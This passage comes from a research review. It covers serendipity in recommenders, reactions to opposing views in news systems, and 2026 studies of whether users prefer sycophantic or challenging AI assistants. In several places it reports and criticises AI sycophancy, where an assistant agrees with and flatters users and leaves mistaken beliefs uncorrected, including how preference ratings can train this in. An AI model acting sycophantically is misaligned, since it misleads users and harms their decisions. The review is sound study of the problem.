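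A real list can be more diverse than another by one measure and less diverse by a different one. Lu and colleagues measured a list's diversity as the average dissimilarity between pairs of its articles. The recommender's top five articles were more diverse than the editors' five by newspaper section (0.74 against 0.60) but less diverse by author (0.87 against 0.93). The study did not measure diversity of viewpoint.

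In late 2019, the newspaper also tested a weighted ranking with 1,108 readers. It gave equal weight to how recent an article was and to the recommender's confidence that the reader would click on it. The recommended articles were more recent, and the accuracy of the ranking did not change significantly in any of the three places where the site displayed it. The newsroom had also wanted the recommender to surprise readers, but the team tested recency because it was easier to build and less likely to expose readers to poor rankings. The result is therefore encouraging about editorial goals in general but does not show how readers respond to surprise.

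### Serendipity as an experience

In the second half of 2024, Binst, Michiels and Smets asked 17 people in Belgium about interesting or valuable discoveries they had made on platforms such as Spotify, Netflix and Instagram. Their paper, *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), concludes that an experience is serendipitous when it is fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. All three are required, but an experience can meet each requirement in several ways.

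An encounter was fortuitous if the person had not been looking for the content and it was also unexpected, hard to find, or a match for an interest they did not know they had. It was refreshing if the content was new to them, different from their usual choices, or a reminder of something they once enjoyed. For example, one man rediscovered Taylor Swift through a TikTok trend and later travelled to a concert. An encounter was enriching if the content intrigued, inspired or moved the person, met a need, or improved their life, even in a small way such as teaching them a better way to cut a pineapple.

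Researchers often defined a serendipitous item as both unexpected, measured as distance from the user's past choices, and relevant, measured as closeness to them, so the two requirements conflicted. Binst and colleagues argue that these definitions mix up two kinds of serendipity, one that broadens a user's taste and one that deepens it. One man bought moccasins he would never have looked for, while another discovered a new wave band from Belarus through a playlist in a genre he already liked. Binst and colleagues also object to adding up scores for the separate components, because an item that is worthless to the user can then still score well if it is surprising enough.

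The interviews contain one discovery that substantially changed someone's habits. A woman who mostly watched fantasy series found a documentary about twins at the top of her Netflix page. In it, a twin on a vegan diet ended up healthier than the meat-eating twin, and the viewer became a vegetarian. A recommendation can evidently lead a person to question how they live. But she had been fascinated by twins since studying psychology, and she drew the conclusion herself, without anyone telling her that her diet was wrong.

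The 2025 account excluded anything with a bad side, so a post that was both motivating and harmful could not count as enriching. Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, dropped that rule when they turned the account into a questionnaire. They had 27 people use a familiar app, fill in a draft and explain their answers aloud, and they revised the wording after every nine interviews. Each statement begins "I encountered…" and ends with a phrase such as "something that surprised me" or "something that sparked my interest". Researchers choose the scales that fit the kind of serendipity they want to study. For example, a session or item meant to broaden someone's taste counts as a success only if the user at least somewhat agrees that it was fortuitous in some way, unusual for them and intriguing, so a high score on one scale cannot make up for a low score on another.

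Binst and Smets gave up the strict rule after a lawyer misread a draft item, which asked whether people had encountered something that might have a negative impact on their life. He said yes because he was paid in dollars and had seen a lot of news about the United States. They had meant to ask whether seeing the news was bad for him, but he had answered that the news itself was bad. They removed the item and now accept that something disturbing to read can still be serendipitous if it is useful to know.

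Measuring how users take corrections requires this distinction, because a correction is often bad news about one's own belief but may be very good to know. The questionnaire can in principle record both, since a user can agree that something was annoying and also that it "helped me realize something new". But it relies on the user to recognise the value, usually right after the session. One interviewee pointed out that it can take time to find out whether something has inspired you, and it surely can also take time to see the value of a correction that stings at first.

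The questionnaire would also need changes before anyone used it on assistants. One way content can be enriching, according to the questionnaire, is by being "positive for my self-esteem", and interviewees associated that item with affirming content, among other things. This may be harmless for a recommender, but a flattering assistant would score well on it. Binst and Smets designed the questionnaire for recommenders and leave other systems to future work. Their interviews show that people understand the questions as intended, but not yet that the answers predict whether people return to a platform or benefit from it.

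### Whether surprises satisfy users

The largest survey on satisfaction, which 3,039 users joined, comes from the first weeks of the same Taobao data collection. *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyses 2,348 responses. Each user rated one product on relevance, novelty, timeliness, unexpectedness, pleasant surprise and satisfaction, and answered ten questions about their general curiosity. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how the ratings depend on each other.

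Pleasant surprise was the strongest predictor of satisfaction, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31, just ahead of timeliness and relevance at about 0.27 each. A coefficient of 0.31 means that a rise of one standard deviation in pleasant surprise goes with a rise of 0.31 standard deviations in satisfaction, if the other ratings stay the same. Pleasant surprise depended most on timeliness, at 0.37, followed by relevance, unexpectedness and novelty. Curious people got only very slightly more satisfaction out of a pleasant surprise, with an effect of 0.04.

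The main result is less impressive than it looks, because people who call a product a pleasant surprise have already said that it pleased them. Unexpectedness is the more interesting rating because it does not imply approval. In the model, it had no direct link to satisfaction and helped only by contributing to a pleasant surprise.

The survey also included an experiment that randomly assigned each user a product from one of four algorithms. One recommended the platform's most-clicked product, and the others aimed at relevance, novelty, or serendipity. Users found the most-clicked product the most unexpected, presumably because it had nothing to do with them, and were least satisfied with it. They were most satisfied with the serendipity algorithm's products, though they found them no more unexpected than those of the relevance and novelty algorithms. They did find them more relevant and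 better timed, even compared with the algorithm designed for relevance, so users seem to have preferred the serendipity algorithm mainly because it made better recommendations.

Films show more clearly what surprise adds, because researchers can ask people about films they have actually watched. *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback* (Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 475 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers. The survey covered 2,146 of the less popular films that these users had recently given at least 3.5 stars out of 5. For each film, users said whether it had surprised them in various ways, whether they were glad they had watched it, and whether it had broadened their preferences. The table shows how each kind of surprise affected the last two answers. Positive numbers mean more agreement, and an asterisk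 marks a statistically significant result.

| What was surprising about the film | Broadened preferences | Glad to have watched it |
|---|---|---|
| The user would not normally have found it alone | 2.12* | 0.19 |
| It differed from the films the user usually watches | 1.87* | −0.03 |
| The user was surprised that MovieLens picked it | 1.09* | −0.45 |
| The user had not expected to enjoy it | 0.60* | −0.91* |

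People reported that every kind of surprise broadened their preferences. None made them significantly gladder to have watched the film, and one made them less glad: when they had not expected to enjoy a film, the odds of a more positive answer were about 60% lower than for other films. Kotkov and colleagues also combined surprise with novelty into eight full definitions of serendipity. Seven were associated with broader preferences, but none had a significant effect on satisfaction.

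The study included only films that the user had rated well, so it left out cases where someone tried something unexpected and hated it. This makes the negative result more striking, because even among films they rated well, people were less glad to have watched the ones they had not expected to like. But they were recalling their expectations, sometimes months later, and a person who felt lukewarm about a film may remember having had doubts from the start.

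Films with a high predicted rating were also more likely to be serendipitous. A recommender that predicts ratings well may therefore supply many pleasant surprises without being designed to, which fits the Taobao experiment.

### What happens in live systems

Surveys record what people say about one item, while field experiments record what they do over weeks, usually without asking how they felt. Taobao has since put a newer serendipity system on its app's homepage. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) describes how a language model, trained on human judgements of serendipity, summarises a user's past behaviour and suggests products that may be both surprising and welcome. In live tests, serendipitous products took up 5.7% more of what users saw, while clicks on them rose by 29.6% and purchases by 27.6%. Because clicks rose much more than exposure, the new system probably picked better surprises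 as well as showing more of them. Overall revenue hardly changed, which suggests that users bought some of these products in place of others. That is a good result for a shop, since it added variety with little effect on revenue. But clicking on an unusual product is very different from reading an argument against one's own view.

A Spotify experiment found that recommendations can also raise engagement while reducing the variety of what each person hears. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) randomly gave some listeners podcast recommendations based on their music history, and gave others the podcasts most popular among people of similar age and background. Personal recommendations raised podcast listening by about 29%. They also made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but listening across all users became about 6% more diverse because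 people differed more from one another. A company that judged the two versions only by how much people listened would choose the one that narrows what each person hears.

The Dutch newspaper saw nearly the opposite. After it introduced personal recommendations, the articles that 115 test readers clicked on became more diverse by section, tag and author, though slightly less so in their wording. The study compared July with August and had no control group, so changes in the news may explain part of the difference. The effect also depends on what personalisation replaces. These readers had previously seen the same five highlighted articles as everyone else, and a personal list could easily be more varied than that.

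*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), by Su, Wang and colleagues at Google, examines a different benefit, which comes from exploration. A recommender explores when it shows items it knows little about to learn who likes them. Ordinary experiments often find that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. The paper explains that they miss the gain because, when a few viewers in the test group try an unknown video and like it, the system starts recommending it to everyone, including the comparison group. On a large short-video platform, the researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the viewers, so that each group could benefit only from its own discoveries. Exploration enlarged the pool of videos that found an audience, and further experiments linked a larger pool to a better experience for viewers over time.

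This is good evidence that a short test can undervalue variety. But much of the benefit goes to later viewers, who get videos that somebody else tried first. Correcting one user does not help an assistant discover anything for the next. If corrections help users over time, it must be for another reason, such as the user avoiding a mistake and coming to trust the assistant more.

### From pleasant surprises to corrections

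Serendipity by definition includes the user's approval, so it is a poor target for an assistant that must sometimes say unwelcome things. Suppose a developer collects ratings of "a pleasant surprise" and trains on them. The user with the knee worry gives the marathon history 4 out of 5 and the physiotherapist's correction 2 out of 5. The ratings don't reflect that the physiotherapist is right, or that the user could have gone on running for years. After enough such ratings, the assistant learns to add delightful facts and leave the mistaken belief uncorrected. Raters who prefer agreement produce the same bias, but here it would be harder to notice because the answers would look varied.

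The research does support the more modest practice of offering alternatives and considerations the user did not ask for. If a user wants a swimming plan because they think running ruins the knees, the assistant can supply the plan and mention cycling, strength training and a gradual return to running. The Taobao results suggest that such additions work best when they are relevant and well timed. An assistant has an advantage over a shop here because the user has just explained what they are trying to do. Leung and Urminsky's users rated broad answers about as useful as narrow ones, which also supports the practice. Curiosity had such a small effect that there seems to be little reason to reserve these suggestions for curious users.

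Even with such extras, the swimming plan may leave the mistaken premise about knees uncorrected, and a user could still honestly call the plan fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant corrects errors has to measure that separately.

These studies are weak evidence that users will like being corrected, because in none of them did a system tell people they were mistaken. They deal with products, films, podcasts and articles, where people can enjoy something new without giving up what they enjoyed before. By contrast, someone who accepts the physiotherapist's argument has to stop believing that running ruins the knees, and perhaps admit to having given friends bad advice. The closest this research comes to challenging people is showing them films they had not expected to enjoy, which broadened their preferences but left them less glad to have watched.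 Corrections might well have the same mixed effect, but testing that guess would require showing people things they disagree with.

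## How readers react to opposing views in news systems

Most research on how people react to opposing views in recommender systems deals with political news, where an article can directly contradict a reader's views. Researchers have changed the mix of views in a list, reminded readers to vary their reading, altered recommendations without asking, and let readers adjust the recommendations themselves. Readers differ considerably in how much opposition they want. In nearly all of these experiments, they could ignore what they did not want, which an assistant's user cannot easily do.

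### How much agreement readers want

In *Presenting Diverse Political Opinions* (2010), Munson and Resnick studied how readers' satisfaction with a collection of political opinion pieces depended on how many items supported or challenged their views. Few readers were satisfied with collections that mostly opposed their views. When most of the items were agreeable, readers split into two groups. Those Munson and Resnick call "challenge-averse" were happiest with agreement, while the "diversity-seeking" preferred some opposing items to none.

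Average satisfaction can hide this split. Suppose a site replaces two of its ten agreeable articles with opposing ones. If half the readers like the change and the other half dislike it about as much, the average stays the same, and its operators may conclude that nobody minds. The diversity-seeking readers wanted some opposing articles in the list, which is much less than wanting every article to oppose their views.

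Munson and Resnick also tested whether highlighting agreeable items or putting them first could make up for having few of them. Neither helped challenge-averse readers. Highlighting seemed to make their satisfaction with mostly agreeable collections more extreme but did not raise it overall, and putting agreeable items first seemed to lower it. The reason is unclear, but perhaps highlighting some items makes it obvious that the rest are from the other side, and readers who work down a sorted list finish with the items they like least. An assistant that lists everything the user got right before correcting them uses a similar order. The comparison is loose, but it is a reason to test the familiar advice to begin with what is right before relying on it.

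Garrett and Resnick (2011), in *Resisting Political Fragmentation on the Internet*, argue from earlier research that people seek support for their opinions more strongly than they avoid opposing views. On this view, a user who believes that running ruins the knees will eagerly open an article that agrees, but will not leave the site because a physiotherapist disagrees in the article next to it. Resnick, Garrett and colleagues (2013), in *Bursting Your (Filter) Bubble*, add that even people who prefer like-minded sources may accept an opposing article if it offers something else they value, such as quality. They suggest that a news site could set a higher quality bar for the opposing articles it shows.

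### Putting opposing views in the list

The most direct approach is to change how the system selects articles. *Sidelines* (Munson, Zhou and Resnick, 2009) describes an early method for sites that rank articles by readers' votes. If 60 readers vote for articles against running and 40 vote for articles in favour of it, a list of the most popular articles may contain none in favour. The Sidelines algorithm picks the most popular article, then temporarily ignores everyone who voted for it, so the other 40 readers decide what comes next. In an online experiment with links from political blogs, readers were more likely to find something that challenged their views in these lists than in lists of the most popular links.

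Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, tested whether people would read opinion pieces with different viewpoints on Blendle, a Dutch news platform. They randomly divided 2,076 users, who had each clicked on at least four recommended articles in the previous two weeks, into two groups. For two weeks, both groups saw three recommendations below selected articles. One group got the three most relevant opinion pieces on the same topic, and the other got the three that differed most in viewpoint.

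Mulder and colleagues measured an article's viewpoint by its framing, meaning how it defines a problem, what it blames, how it judges those causes and what remedy it proposes. One article on the coronavirus might blame government policy for a second wave and call for fixed thresholds for new restrictions, while another might blame careless citizens and call for fines. Software estimated the definition of the problem from the title and opening paragraphs, the causes and judgements from the middle, and the remedy from the end. The researchers combined the differences into a single distance between articles and used it to diversify the list, giving relevance no weight.

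Readers clicked less on the diverse lists. For every 100 people who finished the original article, there were about 31 clicks on the relevance-only lists and 25 on the diverse ones, a statistically significant drop. Clicks per individual article also fell, from 0.11 to 0.087, but not significantly. The paper describes reading behaviour in the two groups as largely comparable, which seems generous. Both click rates fell by about a fifth, so the second result probably reflects noisier data rather than no effect. Once people had opened an article, there was no significant difference between the groups in how often they finished it or marked it as a favourite.

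Readers may have clicked less because the recommendations were less closely related to what they had just read, not because they were avoiding disagreement. When the researchers tested their method on stored articles, going from relevance alone to diversity alone raised the diversity score from 0.55 to 0.79 but cut the relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27. They tested only this most extreme setting on readers, and a milder one might have reduced clicks less. The system had no data on readers' opinions. An article that differs from the previous one may still match what the reader already thinks, so Blendle tested variety within a topic more than disagreement with readers' views. The range of topics was also narrow, with 18 of the 24 original articles about the coronavirus.

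In the diverse lists, recommendations with a thumbnail image got 3.1% more clicks than those without one, and articles with more hearts from other readers also got more clicks, with a correlation of 0.57. Neither relationship was significant in the relevance-only group. Titles rewritten by Blendle's editors made no significant difference in either group. Images may simply attract attention, but Mulder and colleagues point out that hearts may also go to better articles. If so, the link with hearts fits the suggestion that opposing articles need to be especially good.

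An earlier study by Nava Tintarev and colleagues, which the Blendle paper discusses, made 15 people choose between a diverse recommendation and an ordinary one. About two thirds chose the ordinary one, but with so few people, chance could easily produce that split. Developers also use forced choices between two texts to collect preferences for training assistants. Someone who would happily read both articles still has to reject one, and if they reject the opposing view, the data show a preference against it, however slight that preference was.

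### Prompting the reader or changing the system

A gentler approach is to leave the selection of news alone and encourage readers to choose differently. In *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013) tested Balancer, a browser extension that showed a small figure on a tightrope. The more one-sided a person's news reading had been that week, the further the figure leaned and the closer it looked to falling. People with unbalanced reading also got links to sites that were neutral or from the other side. PBS, the American public broadcaster, reported that the extension judged balance by the political leaning of each site, using a list of more than 10,000 news sites and blogs.

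By November 2012, 990 people had installed the extension and completed a survey. A control group waited 28 days before seeing any feedback. Most users read mainly liberal sites, and the feedback had a small but significant effect on these users. The median reader in this group made about 187 visits to listed news pages every four weeks. The effect was equivalent to about four extra visits in that time to a strongly conservative site, or 20 to a fairly neutral one.

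Readers of mainly conservative sites moved a long way towards liberal sites after installing the extension, but they did so almost as much without feedback as with it. Without a control group, the whole change would have looked like an effect of the feedback. There were only about 40 of these readers, too few to detect a small effect. All the participants had also chosen to install a tool for balancing their reading, so they should have been more receptive to a reminder than most people.

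*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) compared reminding people to follow the news with nudging YouTube's recommendation algorithm towards it. The polling company YouGov recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users, who installed a browser extension for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. In the first week, the extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what people watched. For the next two weeks, one group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, with a button that led to YouTube's news section. For another group, the extension quietly played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube would treat the person as someone who watched news. Of every four background videos, one came from a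 left-leaning channel, one from a right-leaning channel and two from centrist channels. The third group received neither the banners nor the background videos.

| Group | News among recommendations, week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | News among videos watched, week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background news videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banners | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| No change | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

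The banners had no observable effect, although they put the news section one click away. The background videos roughly doubled the share of news in people's recommendations and quadrupled its share of what they watched. News still made up 8.7% of that group's viewing in the fourth week, after the background videos had stopped. Neither treatment reduced the number of videos people watched or the time they spent on YouTube, and the group with background videos was active on slightly more days than the control group.

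People evidently watched more news when it appeared among their ordinary recommendations, without needing to be persuaded that news was good for them. When the share of news among recommendations rose by one percentage point, the share of news watched rose by 0.16 points the next day. A one-point rise in the share watched was followed by a rise of only 0.02 points in the share recommended. These are averages across people who mostly came to YouTube for something else, so many of them may well have had no strong objection to news and seldom come across it.

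This is weaker evidence about opposing views. The average political slant of what people saw and watched moved towards the centre, especially among conservatives. But half of the background videos came from centrist channels, and all came from outlets that the researchers had chosen for being reliable and fairly balanced, so people who watched more news did not necessarily meet an argument against their own politics. The extra news also had no measurable effect on the attitudes that Yu and colleagues surveyed afterwards, such as hostility between parties.

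Taken with Balancer, the result suggests that reminders do little unless people already want to change, and even then the effect is small. Leung and Urminsky's prompt to search again was similarly weak. Their prompt to imagine the opposite search worked better, but it required people to think about something specific on the spot, which a banner does not.

For an assistant, the equivalent of the banner would be a line under each answer encouraging users to consider other views, or a button labelled "show me the other side". Most users would probably ignore both. Changing the default answer, as Leung and Urminsky did with their broader chatbot, would be the equivalent of the background videos. That seems much more promising, though users would notice a dissenting answer more readily than YouTube users noticed a few extra news reports.

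### Giving readers the controls

Changing the selection without asking can seem paternalistic, and an obvious alternative is to let readers choose the mix. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this with 102 American voters in late 2021, in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* Each person rated 30 political articles, one at a time, while the system learned from the ratings. Half could only vote articles up or down. The others also had adjustable sliders showing what the system had inferred about their interests and politics on 11 topics. For example, a reader could ask for more conservative articles on taxes while keeping liberal ones on abortion.

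The researchers measured the extremeness and diversity of each person's top 200 recommendations. Extremeness is the average distance from the political centre, from 0 for a list of centrist articles to 2 for a list from the far ends of the spectrum. Diversity is how evenly the articles are spread over five political positions, from 0 if they all share one position to 1 if each position gets an equal share. A list of only centrist articles therefore scores 0 on both.

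On average, people with sliders made their lists less extreme. Those whose lists started in the middle or top third for extremeness lowered it by about 0.4 points, while similar people without sliders changed little. But people who started with the least extreme lists made them slightly more extreme, by 0.15 points, and Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot". Diversity fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. Many readers seem to have used the sliders to replace partisan news with centrist news, without asking for more from the other side.

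People who had the sliders said they enjoyed the articles less, even though they tended to upvote a larger share of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the controls may have demanded too much effort, or that people used them to explore articles that then made them uncomfortable. But people with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work.

The findings about the sliders are tentative, and less certain than the fall in diversity. The groups were small, particularly after the researchers divided them into thirds, and none of the differences between people with and without sliders meets the paper's stricter threshold for multiple tests.

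At the end, the group without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse political views. Their agreement dropped substantially after they saw a chart of the political positions of their articles. People evidently judge the variety of their reading poorly, at least until they see a count. An assistant's users are probably no better at this, so a developer should not take high ratings for "balance" as evidence that the answers were balanced.

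If an assistant had a slider for how readily it disagrees, some users would turn it up. They would probably get more criticism and might appreciate it. Others would turn it down, including some of the users with the most mistaken beliefs. The slider could reasonably control tone, or how many objections the assistant raises to a first draft. But if it also controlled whether the assistant corrects a false claim, users could set the assistant to be sycophantic.

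Few of these experiments could have detected a serious backlash. Mulder and colleagues counted clicks and hearts but did not ask readers what they thought of the diverse lists. Yu and colleagues did check whether people uninstalled their extension, and the treatment groups did so no more often than the control group. That is reassuring about unobtrusive changes, but less so about a product that openly shows people opposing views, because users are unlikely to protest about something they haven't noticed. The closest thing to an objection is the lower enjoyment among Liu and colleagues' slider users, who may have disliked the sliders rather than the opposing views.

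### Fitting the dose to the reader

If some readers enjoy opposing views and others dislike them, a system could show each person a different amount. Liao (2016) argues for this kind of tailoring in *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions*, because people's preference for agreeable information varies with the person and the situation. Liao experimented with labels that show a commenter's position or expertise, and considered whether readers are motivated to be accurate and how much a topic matters to them. A system may therefore need to present opposing views differently to the same person depending on the topic.

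*Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recommender that makes this distinction between topics. It first separates the part of an article's text that reveals its political slant from the rest. It then combines the slants of the articles a person has read, giving more weight to those the person liked, and places the person on a political map by comparing the result with nine typical readers, such as a "solid liberal" or a "core conservative". Finally, it recommends articles read by people far away on that map. Someone who is liberal on guns and conservative on trade could then get conservative articles on guns and liberal ones on trade, which a single left-right score would miss.

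Earl and colleagues report that their method offers more opposing articles on the topics a person reads about, and matches people's political tolerance better than standard methods do. But they tested it on simulated readers, each with a fixed probability of opening each kind of article, such as 94% for a very liberal article on abortion and 10% for a very conservative one. Because these probabilities are fixed, a simulated reader can't become irritated after five conservative articles in a row, or find one surprisingly good and want more. The simulation shows that the method can find opposing articles, but not how real people would react to them.

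Designers also can't easily predict which readers want opposing views. Munson and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted who would respond to Balancer, including personality, ideology, age and gender, and found none. A system that adjusts the number of opposing articles for each reader may therefore have to rely on that reader's behaviour. But if it shows fewer opposing articles to people who skip them, it will end up giving challenge-averse readers what they already agree with, which is how filter bubbles are thought to form.

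If an assistant learned in this way how often to disagree, it would correct a user less often after each annoyed reply. The user worried about their knees might object to two corrections and never get a third. Nobody knows the right share of conservative articles in a liberal's news feed, so it is reasonable to let the reader's taste influence it. But whether running damages healthy knees depends on the evidence, however much the user dislikes being contradicted. An assistant can still adapt how it presents a correction, for example by giving the reasons before the conclusion to someone who dislikes being challenged. The studies of presentation, however, give little guidance on which approach would work.

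### When the reader cannot scroll past

The split between diversity-seeking and challenge-averse people probably carries over to assistants, since it concerns people's tastes and not the format of a news site. Developers should therefore look at how different users react to corrections, as well as at the average reaction. The proportions may be quite different for assistants, because a person can enjoy reading a columnist from the other side and still dislike being told they made a mistake.

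The tolerance that readers showed on Blendle and YouTube is harder to carry over to AI assistants, because it depended on choice. On Blendle, a reader who disliked the look of a diverse recommendation didn't click on it. The figures for finishing articles and giving hearts come only from people who did click, who were presumably the most open to such articles. Nobody measured how the others would have reacted if they had been made to read them. On YouTube, too, people who had news videos played in the background spent more than 80% of their viewing on something other than news.

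Garrett and Resnick's point about reinforcement is also less reassuring for assistants. A reader who sees an opposing article in a list can still read the agreeable ones, but an assistant's correction replaces the agreement the user hoped for. Even a mild desire for agreement, which would do a news site little harm, could therefore make the user unhappy with the whole answer.

Users can get around an unwelcome answer by skimming it, arguing with it, rephrasing the question until the assistant gives in, or asking a different assistant. These take more effort than scrolling past an article, and some leave the assistant's developer with a dissatisfied user. But because the answer is harder to avoid, a correction reaches people who would never have opened the physiotherapist's article. These people need the correction most, and because the news experiments let them skip it, those experiments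 provide almost no evidence of how they would respond.

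## Whether users choose assistants that disagree with them

In 2026, several teams gathered more direct evidence than the news experiments can give. They had people talk to assistants that agreed or argued, then asked them how much they liked the conversation. When people brought a personal problem, more of them wanted the assistant that agreed, though a sizeable minority wanted a less agreeable one. When the questions were mostly economic, people slightly preferred an ordinary assistant to a more flattering one.

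### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report the most thorough of these tests, five studies with 3,075 Americans. They preregistered all five, publishing their main predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

The researchers built three assistants from the same version of GPT-4o, with identical instructions on tone. The sycophantic one was instructed to agree with users and support their views. The neutral one had no instruction about taking sides, and because language models tend to agree anyway, a second pass removed any validating language left in its replies. The challenging one had the neutral one's basic instructions plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

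The first three studies suggest why people might like the sycophantic version. The researchers asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal situation, either with someone close to them or with an AI. People wanted much more understanding (0.77 standard deviations) and recognition (0.64) from a person than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people then talked to an assistant about a situation of their own. They rated the sycophantic version well above the neutral one for understanding (0.54 standard deviations) and recognition (0.73), and about the same for practical advice.

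In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, talked to an assistant, and then imagined raising the same matter with that person. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26).

These were single conversations. For the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group without one. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers wrote the topics around actions that might be unwise, so that agreement could do harm. Ordinary users are often in the right, and the three assistants would have differed less in those cases.

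People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than people with either of the other two. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. These effects did not fade over the three weeks. People in both the sycophantic and neutral groups came to feel more understood over that time, although the assistants had no memory of earlier conversations.

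Outside the conversations, little changed. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the AI over close friends and family as a source of advice | +0.19 | yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 | yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | no |
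| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | no |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | no |
| Rating oneself above the people one knows | +0.11 | no |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | no |

People in the sycophantic group still slightly preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. Their satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, so the researchers think they saw those meetings differently. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group this lead shrank to 0.13, and the researchers used a statistical model to attribute about 41% of the lost satisfaction to the smaller lead.

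The result on satisfaction deserves some caution because the researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory and the difference is small. The comparison is also with the neutral group, so part of the difference could come from the neutral assistant having made people more satisfied. But users would be unlikely to trace such a drop in satisfaction to the assistant, and a rating collected at the end of a chat would not capture it.

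The trial also offers a little evidence on whether being challenged drives people away. Of the participants with an assistant, 15.7% did not complete all 12 sessions, and this share did not differ significantly between the three versions of the assistant. But the researchers paid people to stay, with a bonus for finishing, so participants who were annoyed had a reason to return that ordinary customers would not have.

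### What people chose when they could compare

In the fifth study, each of 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with all three assistants, which were named Model A, B and C and appeared in random order. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with about a third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order made a significant difference.

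The remaining votes split fairly evenly between the other two assistants, so at least one person in five chose the one that argued. That is a large share for a style that companies might expect customers to hate.

The reasons people gave for their choice are more informative than the percentages. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than the other group to call their choice the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. People seem to have wanted different things from the conversation, and each group could reasonably think it had picked the assistant that provided them.

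The wording of the question may have favored the sycophantic assistant, because "Which would you most want to continue talking to?" leads people to think about how pleasant the next few minutes would be. If they had been asked whose advice they would want before signing divorce papers, the challenging assistant might have done better. People also had only three turns with each assistant, which gave them little time to find out whether an objection was sound.

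Hall and Hart's experiment, published online in October 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior*, distinguishes between liking a chatbot and learning from it. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 people each picked a romantic or relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its ordinary form.

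People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart take as a sign that they were thinking harder. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on both enjoyment and thinking.

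However, longer replies are ambiguous evidence of thought. A person whose chatbot asks "what would you lose by calling first?" has to explain themselves, and may write three paragraphs defending their position without reconsidering it. As Lee points out, the experiment measured how much people felt they had learned and how much effort it took to reply, but did not establish whether anyone made a better decision. It also involved only one conversation on one kind of problem. Lee's article reports the direction of the differences but not their size, and it appears on a site that uses AI to write its posts.

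Even so, a company that asks users how much they enjoyed a chat would keep the validating version, while one that asks how much they learned would keep the challenging version. And if ordinary chatbots already feel like validating ones, people who have used only ordinary chatbots may not know what they would think of a challenging one.

### Why more agreement did not always win

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference. As part of a large experiment on how AI advice affects choices, they had people discuss decisions with either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one, without telling them which. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted to use it again for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices determined which chatbot they used later, which gave everyone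 some reason to answer honestly.

People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this last difference could more easily be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann call this strong evidence against demand for greater sycophancy. It is fairly strong evidence that the extra flattery did not make the assistant more appealing, but a drop of 0.07 from an average of about 3.5 does not show that people rejected it, and most probably would not have noticed the difference.

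The subject matter may explain why this experiment conflicts with the others. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were deciding how much of three dollars to share with a stranger, or estimating a fictional person's tax bill. A user has little pride at stake in a tax estimate and just wants the right number. Participants were more eager to consult the chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. But when a user has just ended a friendship, a critical reply is a criticism of something they did. Cheng et al. (2026) found that discussing real conflicts from their own lives with a sycophantic AI increased people's desire to keep using the model. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on choices that involve people's identity or ego.

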